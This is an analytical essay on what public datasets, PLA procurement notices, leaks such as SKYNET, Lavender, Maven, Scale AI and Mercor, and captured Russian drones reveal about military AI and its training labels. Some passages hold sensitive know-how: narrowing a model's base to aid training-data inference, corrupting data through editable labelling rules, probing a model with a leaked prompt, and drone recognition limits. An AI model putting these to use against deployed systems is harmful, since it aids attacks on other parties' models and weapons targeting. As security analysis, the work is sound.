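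Two public datasets from China's Gaofen-3 radar satellite show aircraft at civil airports, according to *Improved YOLOv8 Network of Aircraft Target Recognition Based on Synthetic Aperture Radar*. The satellite could image military airfields just as well, so the public images are probably a selection from a larger archive. However, the selection also includes military targets. *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) uses another Gaofen-3 dataset whose categories include aircraft carriers and destroyers.

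An analyst should also avoid counting one team's choice of images several times, because datasets reuse each other's images. Nearly all the images in ShipRSImageNet come from three earlier collections: 1,846 from FGSD, 1,057 from HRSC2016, and 532 cut from xView, the American satellite dataset. PSP then takes ship images from ShipRSImageNet and aircraft from MAR20. If Arleigh Burke destroyers appear in FGSD, ShipRSImageNet and PSP, this may only be because researchers keep reusing the same pictures, rather than because three teams separately decided that these destroyers mattered.

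### From a university dataset to a military system

None of these datasets shows what the PLA has in service. Li and colleagues trained their detector on four consumer graphics cards and made the code public. A military system would probably use sharper or more recent images, a different label scheme and more than one kind of sensor. Its developers might use MAR20 for early training, or they might not use it at all.

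Published scores give a rough minimum for the PLA's capability. If university researchers can reach an AP of 86 on 20 types of parked aircraft using public images, the PLA can presumably do about as well on similar images, because it can download the same data and code. The scores don't show how much better it could do, and they are little help in judging how well it could identify aircraft in hangars, in bad weather or under camouflage.

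Published label schemes can also show which features researchers want a model to use. For each ship class in PSP, Zhang, Xu and colleagues recorded 11 attributes from Wikipedia, including length, bow shape, funnel, gun type and missile launcher type, and used them as additional training material. Adding details of a ship's structure raised the mean AP from 80.9 to 81.8, and adding all 11 attributes raised it to 82.5. Most of the detector's performance did not depend on the attributes, and the difficulties of deceiving a detector outdoors would still apply, so these results give a navy only weak grounds for disguising its ships' funnels.

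### Reading American datasets the same way

A Chinese analyst could apply the same method to xView. Sun and colleagues note that most of its labels mark buildings and small cars, and that the dataset has only two types of aircraft, "small aircraft" and "cargo plane". Zhang, Xu and colleagues list xView in their comparison as having no specific models of aircraft or ship.

xView's labels are weak evidence of what the United States prioritises or can recognise, because the dataset serves a different purpose from whatever American intelligence agencies use. Those agencies have identified aircraft in satellite photographs since the Cold War, but an analyst who relied on the labels would conclude that the United States gives buildings priority over bombers and can't tell an F-16 from a business jet. A missing category in a Chinese university dataset is equally weak evidence of a gap in what the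 PLA can recognise.

MSTAR is a public US Air Force collection of radar images of ten vehicles, all listed in *SAR ATR for Limited Training Data Using DS-AE Network*. Nine are Soviet designs, including the T-72 and T-62 tanks and the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun. The tenth, the D7, is an American bulldozer. A radar on a small aircraft took the images from several angles, and Sandia National Laboratories provided them.

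MSTAR is better evidence of its owner's interests than a list from Google Earth, because somebody had to obtain each vehicle, position it and fly a radar past it. That effort suggests the vehicles mattered to the Air Force. But the choice also depended on which Soviet vehicles the Americans could obtain. The images date from the 1990s, so they are evidence of what the Air Force wanted to recognise then, not of what its current systems can do.

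### What the PLA asked companies to build

Analysts can only guess why someone chose a dataset's labels, but a request for proposal (RFP) describes what the buyer wants. The most extensive public study of Chinese RFPs is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It covers more than 9,000 AI-related RFPs that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024.

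The researchers used keywords and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to find these RFPs in a larger set of procurement documents. The model also translated the RFPs into English and extracted the main details. The researchers checked some of this output by hand. They also read a large share of the RFPs and consulted the original Chinese for those on command, communications, surveillance and targeting.

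The researchers defined "AI-related" broadly, including hardware that might support AI and work such as collecting or labelling data. The figure of 9,000 is therefore not a count of AI weapons projects, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. Many RFPs had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes.

Finding things under water was a prominent theme. The PLA asked for software to recognise underwater targets from sonar, help torpedoes home in on them, and build three-dimensional images of small objects. It also wanted models of ocean noise, salinity and temperature, which affect how sound travels. Probasco and colleagues link these requests to China's concern about American submarines, which tend to be harder to detect than Chinese ones. No one could have learned of this priority from MAR20 or PSP.

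Probasco and colleagues based their claim of an undersea emphasis on noticing many such requests. They did not count RFPs by task or technique, because some had too little detail and others covered several tasks. They also included some ocean data projects that didn't mention AI, and they assumed a military or security purpose for requests that could have been for research or safety. These choices could make the emphasis look greater than it was, but the sonar and torpedo requests have an obvious military use.

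The evidence on space is weaker. The PLA asked for algorithms to identify objects in orbit, work out which way they were facing, predict their paths and detect unusual movements. Probasco and colleagues present space as a major focus alongside the sea, but found few requests to apply AI to general monitoring of objects in space, and most of those were about collecting data that could later support AI.

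The RFPs on space targeting were shorter and less detailed than the others, perhaps because the work was secret, the tasks were simple, or likely bidders already knew what the buyer wanted. In some of them, "algorithm" might mean ordinary orbital calculations, and the Chinese word for "target" can refer to any object a sensor is meant to detect. The researchers included these doubtful cases. An analyst can infer from the RFPs that the PLA was interested in tracking satellites, but not how much of this work would use AI or whether the PLA intended to attack the satellites it tracked.

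### Requests for data

Some notices concern training data directly. One was for three benchmark datasets and four models for detecting deepfakes. Another was for a library of source material for making deepfakes, drawn from public video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Others were for tools that label video and audio automatically.

A request for data may point to a gap. If the invented army advertised for 2,000 labelled pictures of bridge-layers in snow, a rival could infer a shortage without seeing the model or the existing data. The gap might not last long, though, because the notice is meant to fill it. The army might also have plenty of training images already and want new ones for testing.

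Requests for a capability can similarly hint at weaknesses. In one Chinese notice, the buyer sought better recognition of camouflaged people, presumably because it thought its existing methods could be improved. This is a reasonable inference about what one part of the PLA believed, but it does not show how badly the existing methods performed.

### Notices that have disappeared

Probasco and colleagues don't cite individual RFPs in the CSET study because the documents are sensitive and no longer online. They invite readers with questions to contact them. Other researchers can't easily check whether a quotation is typical or whether a translation leaves out a qualification, so the study is harder to verify than the work on MAR20, a dataset anyone can download.

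The PLA may have removed the notices after realising how much they disclosed, or it may routinely remove old notices, so their disappearance doesn't prove that they revealed something important. There is also some evidence against a complete clampdown. McFaul and Bresnick (2026), in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, cite notices from 2025 and say their collection extends into 2026.

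The notices also show only what the PLA was willing to request publicly. The PLA wrote them for the public, especially for companies that had not worked with it before, and the CSET collection contains no classified documents. Work that the PLA gives directly to established defence firms may never appear in such notices, so the absence of a request doesn't show a lack of interest.

### From a wish to a working system

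A genuine RFP is good evidence that some part of the PLA wanted something at a particular time. For the PLA to get a working system, a company has to make an acceptable bid and build the product, the product has to pass its tests, and a unit has to adopt it. Probasco and colleagues say that the RFPs don't show whether any of this happened, and suggest that the small budgets may mean the PLA had low expectations for each project.

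The requirements in a request for proposals (RFP) show what the buyer hoped for. Precise figures can make them look like proven capabilities, but a supplier might have fallen well short of them. One RFP specified cameras that could detect people and small drones more than 3 km away and vehicles more than 10 km away. Others specified the ability to follow at least 350 vehicles at once, or to identify people from faces turned 60 degrees to the side with up to 97% accuracy.

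The number of similar requests can also overstate how many separate decisions led to them. Probasco and colleagues found that the requirements for security systems at military bases were strikingly alike. Several units may have had the same need, but they may also have copied a template or a supplier's brochure.

In 2025 Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement tenders. About two dozen of the tenders and patents concerned drones that could recognise and follow targets or fly together with little human control. In November 2024 the PLA asked for robot dogs to scout in groups and clear explosives, but Reuters could not find out whether anyone supplied them.

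Patents show a little more than tenders do about how a system might work, because an applicant must describe the invention. In June 2025 the PLA's Rocket Force University of Engineering filed a patent for a system that detects targets in satellite or aerial images, and said it had used Nvidia A100 chips for training. The patent is closer to military use than MAR20 because the applicant belongs to the force that operates China's missiles. But Reuters warns that patents don't necessarily describe technology in use, and it could not establish whether all the products in its review existed.

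Claims in papers and marketing material need even more caution than procurement notices. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The researchers had a reason to make their system sound impressive, whereas a unit writing a tender has some reason to describe its needs accurately, because it may have to use what it buys.

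Even careful analysts can mistake requests for AI systems for evidence of their deployment. McFaul and Bresnick write that their findings show the PLA deploying commercial language models, but their examples are requests to deploy such models. They acknowledge elsewhere that public notices don't support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. The requests are still strong evidence of demand. Reuters saw a dozen tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

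The names of these models could be valuable to an attacker. In a May 2025 notice, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to support research with two models, DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. In experiments by Huang and colleagues on estimating the make-up of training data, attackers did much worse when they didn't know which public model the owner had started from. If the laboratory later fine-tuned either model on private data and an outsider gained access to the result, the notice would have narrowed the possible starting models to two.

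## What leaked documents and exposed labelling work have shown

Unlike dataset papers and buyers' public notices, leaks expose material that its owner meant to keep private, such as a model's error rates or the instructions to labellers. Journalists have published such material, or insiders' accounts, on three military or intelligence systems: the NSA's SKYNET, Israel's Lavender and the Pentagon's Maven. Four other exposures, one from China's internet monitoring industry and three from American companies, are only parallels, but they show labelling work in more detail than anything public about the military systems.

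### SKYNET's seven known couriers

In May 2015 The Intercept published two sets of top-secret slides on SKYNET, an NSA programme that searched mobile phone records for suspicious behaviour. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had given them to journalists. The main set, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), dates from June 2012 and describes an attempt to find couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. The analysts began with a few phones they believed couriers used, then looked for similar patterns of use among about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

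The main figures about the training data are on the slides, so nobody had to attack the model to learn them. The NSA had seven known examples, each a phone number paired with a SIM card, and 80 features describing how a phone was used and where it travelled. The analysts held back one pair at a time, trained the model to tell the other six from random Pakistani phones, and checked how highly it ranked the pair they had held back. Later they added phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", keeping only those with "interesting" travel patterns.

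| Courier examples used in training | Random phones flagged when the model misses half the couriers | Phones already under surveillance in the top 500 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random ranking) | 50% | 0.64 expected | 0.13 expected |
| The seven known pairs | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Those plus numbers from reports | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

Critics used these slides to gauge the system's scale. Privacy International, a campaign group, described SKYNET as mass surveillance that scores all 55 million users of Pakistan's mobile network. An Ars Technica article, which the blog Gorilla Radio reposted, was titled *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016). Across 55 million phones, the model would wrongly flag about 4,400 at a false alarm rate of 0.008%, and about 99,000 at a rate of 0.18%. If Pakistan had 200 courier phones and the model flagged 100 of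 them, about 2% of all the phones it flagged at the lower rate would belong to couriers.

The rates are rough. With only seven pairs, each miss adds about 14 percentage points to the miss rate, and eight false alarms among 100,000 test phones give a false-alarm rate of 0.008%. The analysts also assumed that every random phone belonged to an innocent person, so a real courier flagged among them would have counted as a false alarm.

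The slides don't show that flagging phones led to deaths. They don't mention strikes or give a threshold at which the NSA would act, and the analysts call their results preliminary. Much of the evaluation concerns the top 100 or 500 phones, far fewer than 4,400. The ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015), which summarises the companion slides, lists "analytic triage" as the last of three stages, so people apparently sorted the results before anyone used them. SKYNET may still have contributed to a strike. A related lawsuit might have revealed more, but SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* reports that a judge dismissed it after the government argued that disclosure would expose military matters. The NSA did not tell SPYSCAPE whether it still used the program.

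One result suggests how the model could go wrong. The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. The slides label him a member of al-Qaeda, which he has denied. A reporter who covers al-Qaeda may travel much as its couriers do, but the analysts listed this phone as a finding rather than an error.

A real courier would care most about the features. The companion slides from The Intercept list behaviours such as frequently swapping SIM cards or handsets, often switching the phone off, and using it only for incoming calls. The Ars Technica article treats these behaviours as reasons a phone would be flagged, though it acknowledges that it is speculating about how the NSA detected swapped handsets. The same slide lists "courier machine learning models" alongside the behaviours, so they may be separate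 rules rather than inputs to the model. Anyone who changed their habits in 2015 was reacting to an experiment from three years earlier.

Readers could also estimate how many phones the NSA was already monitoring, a figure that isn't in the slides. A random ranking would put an average of 0.64 phones already under surveillance in the top 500, or about one in 780. If that baseline covers the same 55 million phones, the NSA was already monitoring about 70,000 of them. The estimate is shaky because the slides don't show how the analysts calculated the baseline, but it illustrates how a table of a model's performance results can disclose something about the wider operation.

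### Who counted as an operative in Lavender

Details of Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly identified suspected militants in Gaza, came from interviews with intelligence officers rather than leaked files. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the interviews in April 2024 (copy in the AI Incident Database). According to Fortune (2024), the army trained Lavender to recognise the characteristics of known Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad operatives from photographs, phone data, patterns of communication and social media connections. Lavender then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how many of these characteristics they shared.

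A source who had worked with the training team said the team used the label "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. GZERO Media quotes the source as saying that some of the data came from the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whose staff "aren't considered militants".

Critics inferred that Lavender would mistake civilians for militants, and their reasoning is sound in general. A model trained on civil defence workers labelled "operative" will learn whatever their phone use has in common and give higher scores to other people with similar habits. How much this affected Lavender depends on how many such workers the team included in the training data, and the published accounts don't include that number.

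Another officer's account sounds similar, but the cause may be different. According to testimony on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website, Lavender listed 37,000 people as potential targets at its peak, but the total kept changing with "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the definition was broader, the officer said, the system began to list civil defence personnel and police officers. The army could have broadened it by adding more kinds of people to the training examples, which changes what the model looks for, or by accepting lower scores from the same model, which an officer can reverse in a moment. It is unclear from the testimony which happened.

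The army disputed the account, and its spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, responded publicly, according to SpaceWar. In a statement to The Guardian, the army denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. If that is right, there was no training set of the kind the officers described. The Guardian's own report drew on the same officers' testimony, so it adds little independent confirmation.

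The claim about the labels is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. Even if true, it would have done little to help Hamas avoid a high score, because the officers named broad kinds of data and not the features that mattered most. It suggests a tendency towards false alarms, which mainly endanger civilians.

### Maven's crowd workers

In October 2017 Google, which was building software for the military's Project Maven, sent raw images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, a crowd-work company later renamed Figure Eight. No journalist had yet written about the images, which came from wide-area motion imagery, a technique for watching a large area at once. The Intercept learned of the transfer from Google emails, and an account executive at Figure Eight confirmed the company's role. According to leaked documents, the Pentagon wanted the finished system to let an official click on a building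 and see the people and vehicles associated with it.

The Intercept describes Figure Eight as having many users in Russia and Venezuela, but does not report where the users who worked on Maven lived. It is therefore unclear whether workers in these rival states saw any of the American surveillance imagery.

It is also doubtful that a worker could have learned much from the task. The workers helped the software tell buildings, trees and other objects apart, which a mapping company could also have needed. They did not know who the client was, and one former worker said the platform usually gave only a reason for the task. A foreign intelligence officer on the platform would have had to recognise the images as military just by looking at them.

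The labelling instructions might have been more useful to an adversary than the images. Google's engineers improved the instructions over the following month, and a worker who kept both versions could have compared them to see which rules had caused trouble. The Intercept did not print either version, so outsiders can't check this. An adversary would have learned more about the Pentagon's priorities from Colonel Cukor's public remark about 38 classes of object. The Intercept could not find out whether crowd workers continued to label images for Maven, because Google referred the question to Figure Eight, which did not answer.

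### A labelling prompt on an open server

A Chinese case exposed much more of a label scheme, though it concerns the monitoring of news and public opinion rather than weapons. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found hundreds of gigabytes of articles on an unsecured server linked to the search company Baidu. China Media Project (2025), a group that studies Chinese media, analysed a small part of them. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) puts the whole collection at 300 GB and 133,000 items.

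Each article came with the same instruction for a language model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator" and sort the article into one of 38 categories, for use in "public opinion monitoring services". These instructions are annotation guidelines for a machine labeller. Most of the articles dated from February to December 2024.

The instruction explicitly marks three categories as the most important, with military information first, followed by social developments and current affairs. The description of social developments mentions "social problems, livelihood contradictions, emergencies". Taiwan's political situation, under current affairs, is the only specific example in any of the 38 categories.

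It is less clear whose priorities these are. China Media Project could not confirm that Baidu had created the dataset, and it found no official regulation that used the same three categories. The scheme might come from a regulator, Baidu or a customer. Local governments made up 57% of the clients for such monitoring in 2013, and companies bought it too.

The files also don't establish that the dataset was a tool for censorship, as some commentators described it. The model's instruction was to sort articles, not delete them. The military category included a warning, later removed from the internet, that North Korea had made its region a "powder keg", and a bulletin about goodwill between Indian and Chinese soldiers, which supported the government's own message. The priority categories therefore marked articles that somebody wanted to know about, whether or not they objected to them.

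Other analysts' view that the files showed AI replacing thousands of human censors was at most partly right. *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes the wider system a year later, though it does not discuss this dataset. According to Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, AI tools make the first pass and people still make the final judgement, especially in ambiguous cases. Law attributes this partly to a shortage of training data, since models have fewer examples of dissent to learn from when people censor themselves or use coded language.

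In the files, reports of officials sentenced for corruption appeared under both "social developments" and "current affairs", so the category descriptions apparently don't settle where such stories belong. An outsider with only the instruction might have suspected this overlap, but would have needed the labelled articles to confirm it.

China Media Project also pasted the instruction and an article into Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, which returned one of the listed categories. When a language model does the labelling, anyone with the instruction and the same model can label their own examples. Outsiders can't do this with guidelines written for people, because they don't have access to the human labellers. China Media Project did not know which model the owner used, so Ernie Bot's answers may differ from the original labels. If an army used a public language model to sort intercepted messages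 and its instructions leaked, an adversary could use them with the same model to see how it would sort messages of the adversary's choosing.

### Flock, Scale AI and Mercor

Flock, which sells number-plate cameras to American police, accidentally exposed its labelling work in 2025. Tipsters led reporters to a web panel that tracked its labellers' work, and the exposed material included training guides. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* found that Flock had hired workers in the Philippines, through the freelance platform Upwork, to review footage of people and vehicles in the United States. Wilkins, writing for Futurism, says the tasks included recording a vehicle's colour, make and model, reading its plate and listening to audio of car wrecks.

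The vehicle tasks were an accurate guide to what the cameras could recognise. 404 Media reports that the cameras scan the plate, colour, brand and model of every passing vehicle, and that police can search the results. The audio tasks show that Flock wanted a model to recognise crashes, but not how well it does so. 404 Media also notes that a Flock patent mentions detecting race, though a patent is weaker evidence of what the cameras do.

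In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, a labelling company, had been managing work for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, without the help of a hacker or an insider. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports 85 documents with thousands of pages, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google. The manuals described problems with Google's chatbot Bard, such as difficulty with complex questions, and explained how contractors could help fix them.

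A competitor who read the manuals could have learned Bard's weaknesses from Google's own descriptions instead of inferring them from a table of scores. But manuals like these describe faults that the company is trying to fix. Google had also renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024, so the manuals described an old product by the time of the report.

Outsiders could edit some of the Scale documents as well as read them. Someone who changed a labelling rule could have corrupted the training data without editing any of the examples. TechRepublic calls this a lapse in basic data protection, but does not report that anyone made such a change.

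The breach at Mercor in 2026 was much larger, but outsiders know less about what it revealed. Mercor recruits experts such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data for AI companies. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) traces the breach to LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. On 27 March a group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions, which were available for about 40 minutes and collected passwords and access keys from the computers that ran them. Mercor told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026).

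Lapsus$, an extortion gang, later said it had taken up to four terabytes from Mercor. Many observers feared the files included the AI companies' rules for choosing and labelling data. The Next Web writes only that the breach "may have" exposed those rules, and Nolan calls the reports unconfirmed. Court filings and the hackers' claims list 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. Together these come to slightly more than four terabytes, which leaves no obvious room for a large collection of clients' training data.

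However, labelling rules take up very little space and could be in those files. Nolan mentions that Lapsus$ released samples of what appeared to be internal messages and support tickets, where staff may have discussed a client's instructions. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) says the exposed information included screenshots of contractors' computers. A screenshot taken by Mercor's software while a contractor was working could show both the task and the guidelines.

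The clients' reactions don't show how much they lost. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July Mercor was in talks with investors at twice its previous valuation and still had OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. Those companies may have concluded that they had lost little, or they may have had no good alternative.

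The stolen Mercor files may include the names and social security numbers of more than 40,000 people. A similar breach at a defence contractor could be serious even if no labels leaked, because an intelligence service could use the names to look for labellers to bribe or threaten, including ones who had passed a security check.

### Guidelines compared with images

What outsiders learned depended more on the type of material than on how much of it there was.

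| Case | What got out | What outsiders could learn | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKYNET | Slides about an experiment | Number of known couriers, error rates, some suspicious behaviours | Whether anyone acted on the scores |
| Lavender | Officers' testimony | Who may have counted as an operative | Features, number of examples, whether the account is right |
| Maven | Images and instructions to workers; emails to journalists | Type of imagery, contractor, changes to the guidelines | The rules themselves, who did the work |
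| Chinese dataset | Articles with a labelling prompt | Purpose, categories, priorities, some hard cases | The owner, what happened to flagged articles |
| Flock | Training guides, work panel | Tasks, location of the workers | How well the models performed |
| Scale AI | Project documents | Faults that clients wanted to fix | Whether the fixes worked |
| Mercor | Business and personal files | Contractors' identities | Whether clients' labelling rules were among them |

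Guidelines can reveal more than images because they state distinctions that someone would otherwise have to work out. The invented army's guidelines include a one-sentence rule that labellers mark a vehicle under a camouflage net only if its turret or tracks show. Suppose a rival copies all the training images and their labels, but not the guidelines. The images show 60 vehicles under nets, and labellers have drawn boxes around 45 of them. To discover the rule, the rival's analysts must find the other 15, which the nets are designed to make difficult, notice what they have in common, and rule out the possibility that the labellers simply missed them. If the images came without labels, the analysts could not discover the rule from them at all.

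Guidelines also tend to concentrate on difficult cases, because easy ones, such as a tank in an open field, need little explanation. If an army's guidelines have two pages on telling a howitzer from a tank, a rival can guess that the army's labellers kept confusing them. Sample pictures and successive revisions would support the guess.

Labelling guidelines show what the owner intended, but they cover only the problems that somebody has noticed. The images can reveal a problem the army has overlooked, such as the concrete apron under nearly all of its bridge-layers, which no guideline would mention because the labellers had no reason to think about it.

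Images also show the range, the season and the type of camera. A rival can train a surrogate model on them, although having the training data gave attackers only a slight advantage in the RAND experiment.

Views differ on what most needs protecting. The Next Web argues that a competitor can reproduce a dataset more easily than a training method, so leaked labelling protocols would harm AI companies more than leaked data. According to Breaking Defense, Deborah Frincke, then research director at the NSA, told a conference that the agency could borrow outside algorithms but that sharing data was harder, because data was "precious" and "the lifeblood". Both views may be right for the organisations they concern, since a company can pay doctors to write new examples, whereas an intelligence agency may never get a second chance to record a particular signal.

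Frincke also described how the NSA let its analysts mark a system's findings as right or wrong so that the system could learn from the corrections. A copy of those marks might reveal more than guidelines or images, because it would show where the system had failed in use. Guidelines and images only let an adversary guess where it might fail.

### Leaks that stay secret

Snowden and the Israeli officers publicised these leaks because they objected to what they had seen, reporters because they wanted a story, and Lapsus$ because it wanted money. An intelligence service that copies an opponent's labelling guidelines would rather keep quiet, so the public cases can't show how often states steal such material.

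Publicly reported leaks are an unrepresentative sample of what gets stolen. Newspapers are more interested in surveillance, civilian deaths and famous companies than in a folder of howitzer pictures, which a rival army might value far more. Careless owners are also over-represented, because anyone can come across an open web panel but few people can report what was on a classified network.

Published cases may understate how useful a leak can be. The journalists usually had one set of files and few ways to test their interpretation, which is why many of the inferences remain unresolved. An intelligence service could compare the same files with intercepted messages or a captured drone. Services may also have stolen a great deal of labelling material and found it useless, and the public would be just as unlikely to hear about that.

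A government may also have obtained some of the material in the public cases. According to The Next Web, Lapsus$ began auctioning the Mercor files on dark web forums, where a state could bid anonymously. The Chinese articles were on an unsecured server, and if an intelligence service found them before Hofer did, it had no reason to disclose the find.

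## What captured weapons give away

An enemy that recovers an unexploded weapon can obtain the AI model stored on it. Ukraine has published findings, mostly lists of parts, on several Russian weapons that may carry AI. In 2026 its investigators also reported reading the software on captured drones. Russian forces took apart an American-made drone called the Hornet but reportedly did not obtain its software.

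### Parts and what people infer from them

Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, a military intelligence agency, made most of the finds in the table. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) and *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) relay its accounts of the V2U and the Shahed MS. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes an early Molniya find, and the agency's *War&Sanctions* (2026) covers the missile. The Jetson Orin is a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for robots and machine vision.

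| Weapon | What examiners found | What officials inferred |
|---|---|---|
| V2U strike drone, June 2025 | Jetson Orin, Sony camera sensor, rangefinder, one satellite navigation module, mobile network modem | It searches for and selects targets itself, and steers by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain |
| Shahed MS strike drone, June 2025 | Jetson Orin, infrared camera, jam-resistant satellite navigation, radio modem, video transmitter | It recognises and strikes predefined targets |
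| Molniya strike drone, first find in 2026 | A camera and a computer, with no control antenna | It navigates, finds targets and attacks without an operator |
| S-71 Monochrome cruise missile, August 2026 | Jetson Orin | It may use AI |

The agency presented the V2U's search for targets as a fact and its terrain matching as an assumption, but the parts show only that the drone could do either. The V2U's entry in the agency's online catalogue is more cautious and reads "automatic targeting possible", according to SMG Conferences, a conference organiser. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that the drone could find and attack Ukrainian forces only if its models were well trained, and that nobody outside Russia knew what they had been trained on. Calibre expected armoured vehicles and howitzers to be easy to recognise, and the civilian cars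 that both armies use near the front to be much harder.

Sources disagree about whether an operator can fly the V2U through its modem. The agency reported that an operator could do so over a mobile network, using a SIM card from a Ukrainian company. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, reports that Ukrainian examiners found none of the components an operator would need. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* treats their absence as evidence that the drone is fully autonomous. The two accounts may be based on drones from different batches.

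Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, believes Russia has used V2U flights to train its models. Calibre notes that this would work only if the Russians recovered the drones or received data from them. The drone's modem could send images back before the drone exploded, though no one has reported intercepting any.

The Shahed's parts also fit more than one explanation. Khrystoforov writes that the computer can compare camera images with stored models "for targeting or selecting targets". The software might keep the drone pointed at a truck that a person has chosen, or it might choose the truck itself. The radio modem and video transmitter would let an operator choose the target.

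Analysts had faced the same problem with an older Russian drone, the Lancet-3. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded from a Jetson module that the Lancet could seek and track objects autonomously. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet attacking a fast boat told CSIS that it seemed to fly more like a drone under human control. CSIS also drew on an interview in which a Lancet operator said that a feature called "Ira" could take over for the final approach. The Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, sells software called IRRA for civilian drones that inspect energy facilities and look for fires, and CSIS concluded that the military drones run the same software. The similar names make this plausible, but they don't show that the civilian and military versions recognise the same things.

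Hardware missing from a captured weapon is stronger evidence of what the weapon can do than hardware that is present. CSIS reports that examiners of the Orion, a large Russian reconnaissance drone, did not find the kind of computer that onboard AI typically requires. The Orion therefore probably does not recognise targets by itself, although software on the ground could still analyse its video.

The Ukrainian agency publishes parts to help other countries trace the suppliers and tighten sanctions. It published the missile's module along with 34 other components. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), markings on the module show it was made in March 2025, after the West had restricted such exports to Russia. If the agency also read the module's memory, it had good reason not to say so.

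### What the hardware limits

A computer's memory limits the size of the model it can run. A model with ten million weights stored in one byte each takes up 10 megabytes, but one with ten billion weights stored in two bytes each takes up 20 gigabytes and won't fit in 8 gigabytes of memory. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian companies training small models on small datasets so that they run quickly on cheap chips.

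An adversary can learn almost nothing about the label scheme from the computer's memory capacity, however. If a detector calculates each category's score from 256 numbers, adding a category takes only 257 more weights, so the same computer could hold a model with six categories or several hundred.

Processing speed limits how often the drone can analyse new images. A drone diving at 200 km/h covers about 56 metres a second. If its computer needs half a second for each image, it can analyse only about ten images in the last 300 metres.

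The camera limits the range at which the software can recognise a target. In images 4,000 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a six-metre truck spans about 42 pixels at 500 metres and about 10 at two kilometres. If the software shrinks each image to 640 pixels across to save time, the truck spans about seven pixels at 500 metres. An examiner can measure the lens and the sensor, but has to read the software to learn how much it shrinks the images. CSIS puts the recognition range of Ukrainian systems at about one kilometre on average in combat and two kilometres in ideal conditions, up from 300 metres earlier.

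The type of camera also limits when a drone can recognise objects. The infrared camera in the Shahed MS would work at night. It may also be evidence that Russia trained a model on infrared images, because a model usually needs them to recognise objects in infrared. But the camera might only supply video to an operator, which would require no such training.

A wreck reveals the limits of only that version of the weapon. Shumlianskyi (2026), in *American Hornet*, reports that the Hornet carries two daytime cameras, which usually acquire targets from 300 to 500 metres away. But Hornets have also reportedly attacked at dusk, and Russian reports from early spring 2026 describe an experimental thermal camera. Anyone who relied on an older wreck would have underestimated the danger at night.

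### The software on the Molniya

The public evidence on the Molniya improved in August 2026. TechRadar's account of the first find had noted that no independent laboratory had confirmed which chip the drone carried. ZN.ua's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні* reports that Ukrainian air defence commanders first suspected the drones were autonomous because they had Nvidia modules and no antennas, and that investigators later confirmed they were.

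Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times report that provided the confirmation. On 6 July a Molniya crashed near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Its operators had sent it to the station, but Ukrainian experts believe it was meant to pick the exact target itself. They found the Molniya's computer unencrypted and read its terrain images and the code listing the kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack.

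This is a rare publicly reported case of someone reading a captured AI weapon's categories, but the accounts give only a few of them. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) mentions petrol station infrastructure, and other accounts mention propane tanks. It is unclear whether "propane tank" is a label in the code or the investigators' example of what the drone might attack.

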